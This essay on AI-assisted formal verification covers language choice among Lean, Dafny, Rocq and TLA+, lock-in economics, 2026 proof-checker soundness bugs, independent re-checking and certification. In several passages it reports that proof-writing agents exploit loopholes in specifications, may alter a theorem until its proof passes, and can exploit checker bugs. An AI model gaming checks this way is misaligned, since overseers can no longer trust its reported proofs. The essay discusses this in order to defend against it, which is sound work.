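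Sometimes one person uses two languages on the same code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of parallel steps).

Work on the other languages continues:

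- **Dafny.** Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) introduced dafny-annotator, which uses a language model and a search to add missing proof hints. Researchers at Amazon have since trained several models for Dafny.
- **Verus.** Microsoft Research built VeruSyn.
- **Rocq.** Viennot and colleagues, who built the agent tools for Rocq, work mostly at the French institute Inria.
- **TLA+.** In 2025 the TLA+ Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA ran a contest for work that combined TLA+ with generative AI.

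The big sponsors also back more than one language. Lean and VeruSyn both began at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, where Syme works. Amazon uses both Dafny and Lean for software that controls access to its cloud services.

These are only the projects that people chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate what share of assurance teams uses each language. They do show that model skill hasn't pushed the most capable teams towards one language for software, because Claude was good enough at Lean, Rocq and Verus for teams to choose between them for other reasons.

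### Why Amazon moved Cedar from Dafny to Lean

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for writing authorization policies, which determine who may do what in a piece of software. Its developers write the production code in Rust and keep a formal model alongside it. They prove that the model has the right properties, then run the model and the Rust code on the same inputs to check that they agree. The model was originally written in Dafny.

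Cedar's *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (2023) proposed the move from Dafny to Lean on 12 October. The team accepted the proposal on 24 October and added the first Lean code two days later. On 8 March 2024, Cedar released a version that deprecated the Dafny model.

According to the proposal, Cedar's developers made the move because of the kind of proof they needed. Dafny had worked well for basic security properties, such as the rule that a policy denying access overrides one that allows it, and the largest of these proofs had about 200 lines. Theorems about the policy language as a whole were harder. For example, the proof that a policy accepted by Cedar's validator can never cause a type error on valid input took about 2,000 lines in Dafny. The developers had to spell out such proofs in detail to keep them from breaking or slowing down, and they judged a proof assistant better suited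 to that.

Cedar's proposal to move from Dafny to Lean doesn't mention AI. Models' skills would have favoured staying with Dafny, both then and for some time afterwards. Two years later, GPT-5 still solved 66% of vericoding tasks in Dafny and 18% in Lean. Cedar is therefore evidence that developers will change languages for a better fit, but we can't tell from it whether they also do so for better AI help.

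The developers also argued for moving quickly. Cedar's model had only about 6,000 lines, and they wanted to port it before starting on further proofs, because switching would only get harder. They later developed *SymCert*, a Lean framework for building verified tools that analyse Cedar policies, and used it to verify five analyses in an Amazon service. Moving back to Dafny would now mean rebuilding all of that. The Lean project's website presents Cedar as a success story in *Lean Powers Secure Software at AWS*, which may attract other users.

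Amazon kept using Dafny. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how engineers spent four years using it to rebuild the Amazon Web Services authorization engine, which receives a billion requests per second. They had to prove that the new engine behaved like the old one, so the task was to verify a working program. Dafny's automation suits this work better than it suited proving theorems about the whole Cedar language.

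### What developers and users want

*ITPEval* presents the division between languages as a problem. Someone working in Isabelle can't use a theorem from Mathlib, so people prove the same mathematics several times, and each community's models have less text to learn from. The paper proposes better translation, which would keep all four proof assistants in use. Wang and colleagues argue more strongly for gathering in Lean. They want CompCert and similar Rocq projects to be available there because agents are getting better at writing Lean proofs.

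Xu and colleagues think researchers who moved to Lean had to accept weaker automation and spend heavily on new training data, although they still got excellent results. Martin Kleppmann expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software development, and Willison (2025) summarises this as a case for languages "like Dafny, Nagini, and Verus", which programmers could use without learning to write proofs step by step.

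Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, think it matters less which language wins. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification, the assumptions and the choice of formalism. A distributed protocol may need a model checker that explores how its messages interleave, while a compiler needs a proof about every program it could receive. If they are right, an AI model's skill in one language shouldn't determine which formalism to use for every task.

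### How an early lead can become permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) describes how one technology can take over a market. In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B. Each adoption makes a technology more useful to later arrivals, for example because more people write tools for it. Economists call this increasing returns.

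Suppose technology B suits one group better than technology A by 10 units, and each adoption adds 1 unit to a technology's value. People in this group will choose B until A is more than 10 adopters ahead, and then they will choose A. Because people arrive in random order, the lead rises and falls until one technology is so far ahead that even the group better suited to the other chooses it. From then on, everyone makes the same choice. The winner depends partly on who came first, so it may not be the technology that would have served people best.

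A formal language becomes more useful as more people use it, for several reasons. Its users write public text, which makes models better at the language. They also build tools, and Viennot and colleagues note that developers train new models to use existing tools. Lean's history in mathematics fits this pattern well, including the way it drew people from Isabelle, which had more text and better automation.

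Transfer weakens the effect, because users of B also benefit when models learn A. A simple formula shows how:

A's lead over B = fit(A) − fit(B) + a(1 − t)(share(A) − share(B))

Here "fit" is how well a language suits the task, "share" is its share of users and text, a is the weight given to share, and t is transfer, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In an invented example, B's fit is 0.2 higher than A's, a is 1, and the shares are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

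| Transfer (t) | A's advantage from its larger share | B's advantage in fit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.20 | B |

With no transfer, newcomers choose A, and its growing share makes it even more attractive. At a transfer level of t = 0.6, they choose B, so A's share begins to fall. A could have won at that level if it had started with more than 75% of users. Above t = 0.8, A couldn't win even if it started with 100% of users.

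Nobody has measured t between formal languages in a current model, but there is some evidence on the other quantities. The value of a larger share (a) seems to have fallen for languages that the best models already know. Opus 5.5 did almost equally well in Verus and Lean on VeriContest's programs, although Lean has far more public text. For a language such as PAT, which models had barely seen in 2025, a larger share would probably still help a great deal.

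Each language's share of public text can also change much faster than before, because one sponsor with enough computing power can now produce more text than volunteers wrote in decades. Claude's 180 million lines of Rocq, for example, are about 33 times the length of Isabelle's whole archive. They may add little as training data, though, since they are all proofs about machine code, and VeruSyn's results levelled off after a small fraction of its programs were used.

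How well a language fits depends on the task, so Amazon can sensibly use two languages for authorization. Different groups of users could therefore settle on different languages, such as Lean for mathematics and perhaps TLA+ for distributed protocols.

Arthur's model also assumes that people choose once and never switch. Translation by agents makes that assumption much weaker, as the CompCert and *lf-lean* projects show. But both projects moved work from Rocq to Lean, and if most ports go in that direction, translation will speed up concentration rather than keep the languages in balance.

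### What models choose when nobody names a language

Agents might also add to the concentration by choosing the popular language themselves, and there is some evidence of this from ordinary programming. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Love Python*, gave eight models programming tasks without specifying a language. On standard benchmark problems, the models used Python 90–97% of the time. When they had to start new projects for which Python was a poor fit, they still used it in 58% of cases. In 83% of these project tasks, the models' choice of language contradicted their own recommendation.

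A similar habit could lead an agent to choose Lean when a user asks it to "verify this code", even if Dafny or TLA+ would suit the code better. A user new to formal methods is unlikely to object, and the finished project then adds to Lean's share.

The comparison is limited because Python is far more popular than its rivals among programmers of every kind, while Lean's lead is mainly in mathematics. Verification teams also tend to choose their tools deliberately, as Cedar's developers did, and existing code can narrow the choice. Verus, for example, works only with Rust. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents may behave differently.

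A direct test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could ask current agents to verify a property in each of a varied set of repositories, without naming a language, and record what they choose. Experts who hadn't seen those choices could say which language they would have used. The test should include systems that suit a model checker, because an agent that picks Lean even for those would be choosing more from habit than for fit.

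## What concentration would do to the strength of assurance

If assurance work concentrated on one formal language, its users would probably get better-tested checkers, bigger shared libraries and more people able to review a specification. They would also be exposed to the same faults, and some would have to state their requirements in a language poorly suited to them. Some of these effects can be weighed because in 2026 people began using AI models to search proof assistants for ways to prove false theorems.

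### What users of one language can share

Wang and colleagues list what other researchers have built on CompCert in Rocq: logics for proving C programs correct, static analysis and verified operating-system kernels. These fit together because they share one definition of C. A team that verifies a program and a team that verifies the compiler can combine their theorems only if both use the same definition.

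People who can read specifications are scarcer than proofs. If an organisation has six such readers, two for each of three languages, each specification can have at most two readers. That limit rises to six if they all read the same language and the specifications are written in it.

Users of one language can also share checkers. Lean can export a finished proof in a simple format, and anyone can write a program to check the exported file. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests such programs, had five separate checkers in February 2026, according to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive. By late November it had 36 entries, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The entries are not all independent. For instance, nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda, the main external checker, according to its Lean Kernel Arena page. Still, few formal languages have enough users to attract this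 much effort.

### Bugs that let false theorems through

A soundness bug that allows one contradiction allows a proof of any theorem. Lean's developers fixed a run of these bugs in 2026, several of which people had found with the help of AI:

- On 22 July they fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it allowed a proof of any theorem, but only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel.
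- On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It exploited a different kernel bug. The notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn that this one worked even through comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from an untrusted source.
- The August release, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator.
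- In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). While using GPT-5.6 for code review, it had found that a compiled string function in Lean didn't match its logical definition. A proof that trusts the result of running compiled code could therefore establish something false.
- *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), also from September, closed three more routes to a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them, using the company's internal models.

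Rocq had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a fault in Rocq's termination check. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if each call gets a smaller argument than the last, which guarantees that the function stops. When two functions called each other, the check could miss that an argument was growing. A user could then define a number n equal to n + 1, from which it follows that 0 = 1. The bug lasted from version 8.20 until 9.2.0.

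A second Rocq bug, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, affected universe checking, which blocks paradoxes about types that contain themselves. A module could turn the check off locally. After the module ended, Rocq reported that the check was on again, but the kernel kept accepting inconsistent definitions. Fedora, a Linux distribution, shipped a fix with Rocq 9.3.0 in October (Red Hat Bugzilla, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, 2026).

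Rocq's audit command, `Print Assumptions`, is supposed to list everything a theorem assumes, but it gave both of these false proofs a clean result. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a third false proof that passes the audit. Rocq's standalone checker, coqchk, rejects that one, so teams that rely on the audit alone are taking an avoidable risk.

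Isabelle had a simpler problem in its December 2025 release, which accepted builds containing the placeholder `sorry` because of a mix-up between two options. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) announced a replacement in January.

Dafny and Verus have a different weak point, the SMT solver. They normally rely on its answer without a proof that a small kernel could check, so a solver bug can lead them to accept a faulty program. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes such a bug in cvc5, a solver popular for verifying cryptographic programs. Dafny normally uses another solver, Z3, so this bug is only an example of the risk.

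The number of bugs found in Lean doesn't show that it is less sound than the others, since people and models have searched it so hard. The Lean Language Reference notes that the September bugs need deliberately constructed input, which an ordinary development doesn't contain. In an older mailing-list thread started by Schmalz, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote that he had seen many pieces of work spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or irrelevant properties, but never one spoilt by a soundness bug.

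That reassurance depends on who writes the proofs. Paulson was describing people who wanted their theorems to be true. An agent under pressure to finish a proof may submit anything the checker accepts, much as the agents in earlier sections exploited loopholes in specifications. OpenAI's agent produced two distinct exploits from just one of the September issues. Teams should therefore treat agents as an untrusted source of proofs.

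A valid proof about a program doesn't rule out bugs in the software that runs it. *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes an attempt to break a verified compression library in Lean with automatically generated files. A 156-byte ZIP file could make Lean's runtime write past the end of a buffer. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, so every compiled Lean program contained the same faulty code. If all verified software ran on Lean, one such bug would be in all of it.

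### How much a second checker helps

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both accept one invalid proof in 1 million (1,000 × 1,000).

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. Let p be each checker's failure rate and c the share of its failures that have a common cause. The rate at which both fail is then

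c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. Sharing a tenth of their failures makes the pair a hundred times less reliable. The last column below adds a third checker and assumes that common faults defeat all three:

| Failures with a common cause | Two checkers both fail | Three checkers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
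| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Once a tenth of failures have a common cause, a third checker adds almost no assurance. Making the second checker as different from the first as possible adds much more.

Nobody knows c for real checkers, but the bugs of 2026 show how checkers come to share faults. Sometimes two programmers make the same mistake. One of the September bugs was in a test of whether an expression is a proposition, and nanoda also accepted the false proof. Copied code is another cause. The checker lean4lean had the bug behind the Collatz disproof because its developer had ported the faulty code from the official kernel. Checkers may also share a runtime. Another September bug was in how Lean's runtime counts references to objects in memory, and only kernels that don't use this runtime were certain to be unaffected.

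The arena gives a rough measure of how often checkers fail together. It tests every checker on 97 invalid proofs, and in late November, 27 of the 36 entries accepted none of them. Six of the other nine accepted the same one. Two of those six, lazylean and vow-lean-kernel, are written in different programming languages and accepted three and two invalid proofs respectively. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be 97 × (3/97) × (2/97), or about 0.06, but they share one. The numbers are tiny, and test authors choose difficult cases where overlaps are likely, so this shows that failures cluster but not how much they would in practice.

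A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs today, but several of the tests seem to reproduce bugs that it had in the summer. A checker can still have unknown faults after its developers fix every known one. Trying to prove a checker correct is another way to find faults. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) proved parts of a Lean checker correct and found one soundness bug in the process.

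Multiplying failure rates makes sense only if invalid proofs arise by accident. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, through an unrelated bug. skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that the official kernel never processed one expression in the proof, while nanoda processed it but didn't check the name of a type inside it. The proof contained exactly the kind of expression that nanoda would let through.

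Protection against someone who searches for bugs depends on whether each checker has any exploitable bug at that moment. If two checkers each have an independent 20% chance of having one, and one proof can exploit both, an attacker succeeds 4% of the time. That is a useful reduction from 20%, but still far above one in a million. Prompt updates are also very valuable, because an attacker can only exploit bugs that are still present. Nanoda's developer had already fixed its bug when Kumar published, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after they received the report.

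How a tool receives the proof also matters. In January, according to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, one malformed input got past two tools for rechecking Lean proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify. It did not get past comparator, which first exports the proof as text and so doesn't reuse damaged objects from memory.

### When every checker receives the wrong statement

A second checker gets the same theorem as the first. If that theorem leaves out a requirement, both checkers will correctly accept a proof of the theorem, however different their code is.

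Suppose one specification in 100 fails to express what its author meant, and faults in the checker add a risk of one in 1,000. Replacing the checker with a perfect one would reduce the total risk only from about 1.1% to 1.0%. The share of faulty specifications may be far higher when AI writes them, judging by the 1,091 empty statements in the first draft of the CompCert port and the flawed specifications in most benchmarks. Reviewing specifications can therefore reduce risk much more than adding checkers.

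The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that changing the theorem is not a proper way to repair a broken proof. Many repairs to ordinary programs do change what the program is supposed to do. An agent used to programming may therefore change the theorem until its proof works, and no number of checkers will reject the result.

To catch such errors, a team needs a second source for the statement. Two people could formalise the same English requirement separately and then try to prove the results equivalent. The team could also test a formal model against the running software, as Cedar's developers do. Both methods work in any language, though a team will find a second author more easily in a popular one.

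If 50 projects use the same definition of computer memory from a shared library, many people have a chance to notice a mistake in it, but until somebody does, all 50 have the wrong guarantee.

### Properties that suit the popular language badly

A language that models write well may still be a poor choice for a particular requirement. Take the rule that a server must eventually answer every request:

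```
\A r \in Requests : asked[r] ~> answered[r]             \* TLA+

∀ r n, asked r (s n) → ∃ m, n ≤ m ∧ answered r (s m)    -- Lean
```

In the Lean version, `s` is an infinite run of the system and `s n` is its state after n steps. Lean can state the property, but the author then needs to prove it, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the design or the attempt was at fault, whereas TLA+'s model checker can print a run in which a request waits forever if the rule can fail. Designers who are still changing a protocol usually need that counterexample much more than a proof.

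Tool builders can narrow this gap without creating a new community. Veil, a framework inside Lean, offers its own notation for distributed protocols and sends many of the proof goals to SMT solvers. If more tools did the same, a single proof assistant could host several specialised languages, and much of the objection to concentration would disappear. But someone has to build each language, and at first there will be little text in it to train models on.

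A team that chose Lean because agents write it well might have to leave out the machine-level code that most needs verifying. Verus works on Rust source directly, but Rust code usually reaches Lean through the translator Aeneas, which becomes part of the trusted base and mainly handles safe Rust. Operating systems and device drivers also need unsafe Rust, which can control memory directly.

Concentration would also affect systems that are already verified. seL4's proof applies to particular versions of the code, so whenever engineers change the kernel, someone has to repair the proof. New versions of Isabelle can also break proofs. If Isabelle's experts moved to Lean, the existing proof would stay valid for the old kernel but gradually stop applying to the kernel people run.

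Agents could do many of those repairs, or port the proof to another language. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, only a third longer than the part of CompCert that Wang and colleagues ported. But checking the port against the original would require people who can read Isabelle, so it would be much safer to attempt it while those people are still around.

### What certification requires

Makers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C. Its companion document on formal methods, DO-333, requires a notation with mathematically defined syntax and meaning. Developers must also justify every assumption and justify that their method of analysis is sound. DO-333 doesn't prescribe a language.

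DO-330 covers tool qualification, in which a team shows that it can rely on a tool without checking the tool's output by other means. A proof checker can fail to detect an error but can't insert one into the aircraft's software, so it needs much lighter qualification than a code generator. A model that writes proofs shouldn't need qualification if a qualified checker verifies all its proofs. These rules suit AI-written proofs rather well. Human reviewers are still responsible for showing that the formal requirements are the right ones.

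The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, requires formal models only at its highest levels and leaves the choice of language open. But France's cybersecurity agency has published guidance on using Rocq in these evaluations, so a Rocq project can follow rules that evaluators already know. A team using a newer language would first have to agree on such rules with its evaluators.

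Certification therefore slows a change of language mainly for projects that are already approved. They would have to qualify a new checker, justify its soundness and assumptions, and show that the translated requirements still match the originals. A new project would have much less of this work to do.

Frequent releases cause trouble even if a team never changes language. Lean's developers changed its kernel in July, August and September 2026. A team that stayed on version 4.32.0 to protect its qualification would keep every bug fixed in later versions, while a team that upgraded would have to reassess the tool each time. Having several independent checkers could help, because a team could qualify a small one that rarely changes.

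### What proposals for guaranteed safe AI need from a language

Some researchers want to use formal proofs to show that an AI system itself is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides a certificate that people can audit.

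The proposal doesn't choose a formal language, but a world model needs one that can express uncertainty and continuous physical quantities as well as the steps of a program. Dafny's solver is poorly suited to that. Lean is a better starting point because Mathlib includes a large body of probability theory, though modelling a power grid or a hospital would take much more. Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme, planned to build a new language for such models and their certificates.

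These proposals also create the hardest conditions for a proof checker, because the proof may come from a powerful AI system that nobody trusts yet. Kernel exploits matter more here than anywhere else. But an incomplete world model is probably the greater danger, because the certificate covers only the effects that the model includes.

### How the remedies compare

Independent re-checking is the remedy that needs the fewest resources, and it already works. In the arena's measurements, the fastest checker checks all of Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for Lean's official kernel. Anthropic rechecked every theorem behind Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

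The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wants to make rechecking proofs routine by February 2027. Its roadmap includes a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel or an alternative, and a "paranoid" setting that uses every kernel shipped with Lean. A project called Palomar will also record the exact statement of each registered theorem along with reviewers' comments, which should help people judge whether the theorem states what was intended, something checkers can't do.

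**Proof export** moves a proof into another proof assistant. Re-checking within Lean can't reveal a fault in Lean's logic, but if the proof also passes in a different logic, that would be good evidence that there is no such fault. Exports could also keep old proofs usable if the community around their original proof assistant declined. *ITPEval* lists several systems for this. OpenTheory exchanges proofs between HOL Light and its close relatives. Dedukti handles a wider range by representing the rules of each logic in one common framework, so that a single small program can check proofs from many sources. The Logipedia project used Dedukti to offer the same library of arithmetic to several proof assistants, including Rocq and Lean.

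Proofs exported from one formal language to another are hard to use. Each library has its own definitions of basic objects such as real numbers, so an exported theorem may apply only to the source library's version and be unconnected to the target library's. Exported proofs are also usually too low-level for people to maintain. Agents write more natural translations, but nothing guarantees that these mean the same as the original. Combining the two methods seems promising. An agent could write a readable statement in the target language and then prove that the exported theorem implies it.

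Shared intermediate formats let several languages start from the same source. Sail, a language for describing processors, can generate definitions of the same instruction set for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Verification teams can then choose different proof assistants and still agree on how the processor behaves. But a mistake in the Sail description carries over to all of the generated definitions, so this remedy replaces the separate errors of independently written definitions with a shared one.

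**Funding for neglected languages** is the only one of these remedies that preserves a good fit between language and property. Earlier results suggest that the money would achieve more if spent on an interface for agents, faster checking and good documentation than on paying people to write millions of lines of training text. TLA+ deserves some of the funding because proof assistants can't fully replace its model checker, and Isabelle deserves some because proofs like seL4's are written in it.

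Rocq would also benefit from its own version of the Lean arena, and much of the material for one exists. Its developers have kept a list of critical bugs since version 8.0, when the system was still called Coq. In the list for version 8.20, one heading under unfixed bugs concerns something incorrect that both the kernel and the separate checker accept. Anyone who wrote a new Rocq checker could use a public suite of invalid proofs, built from that list, to show that the new checker doesn't share the fault.
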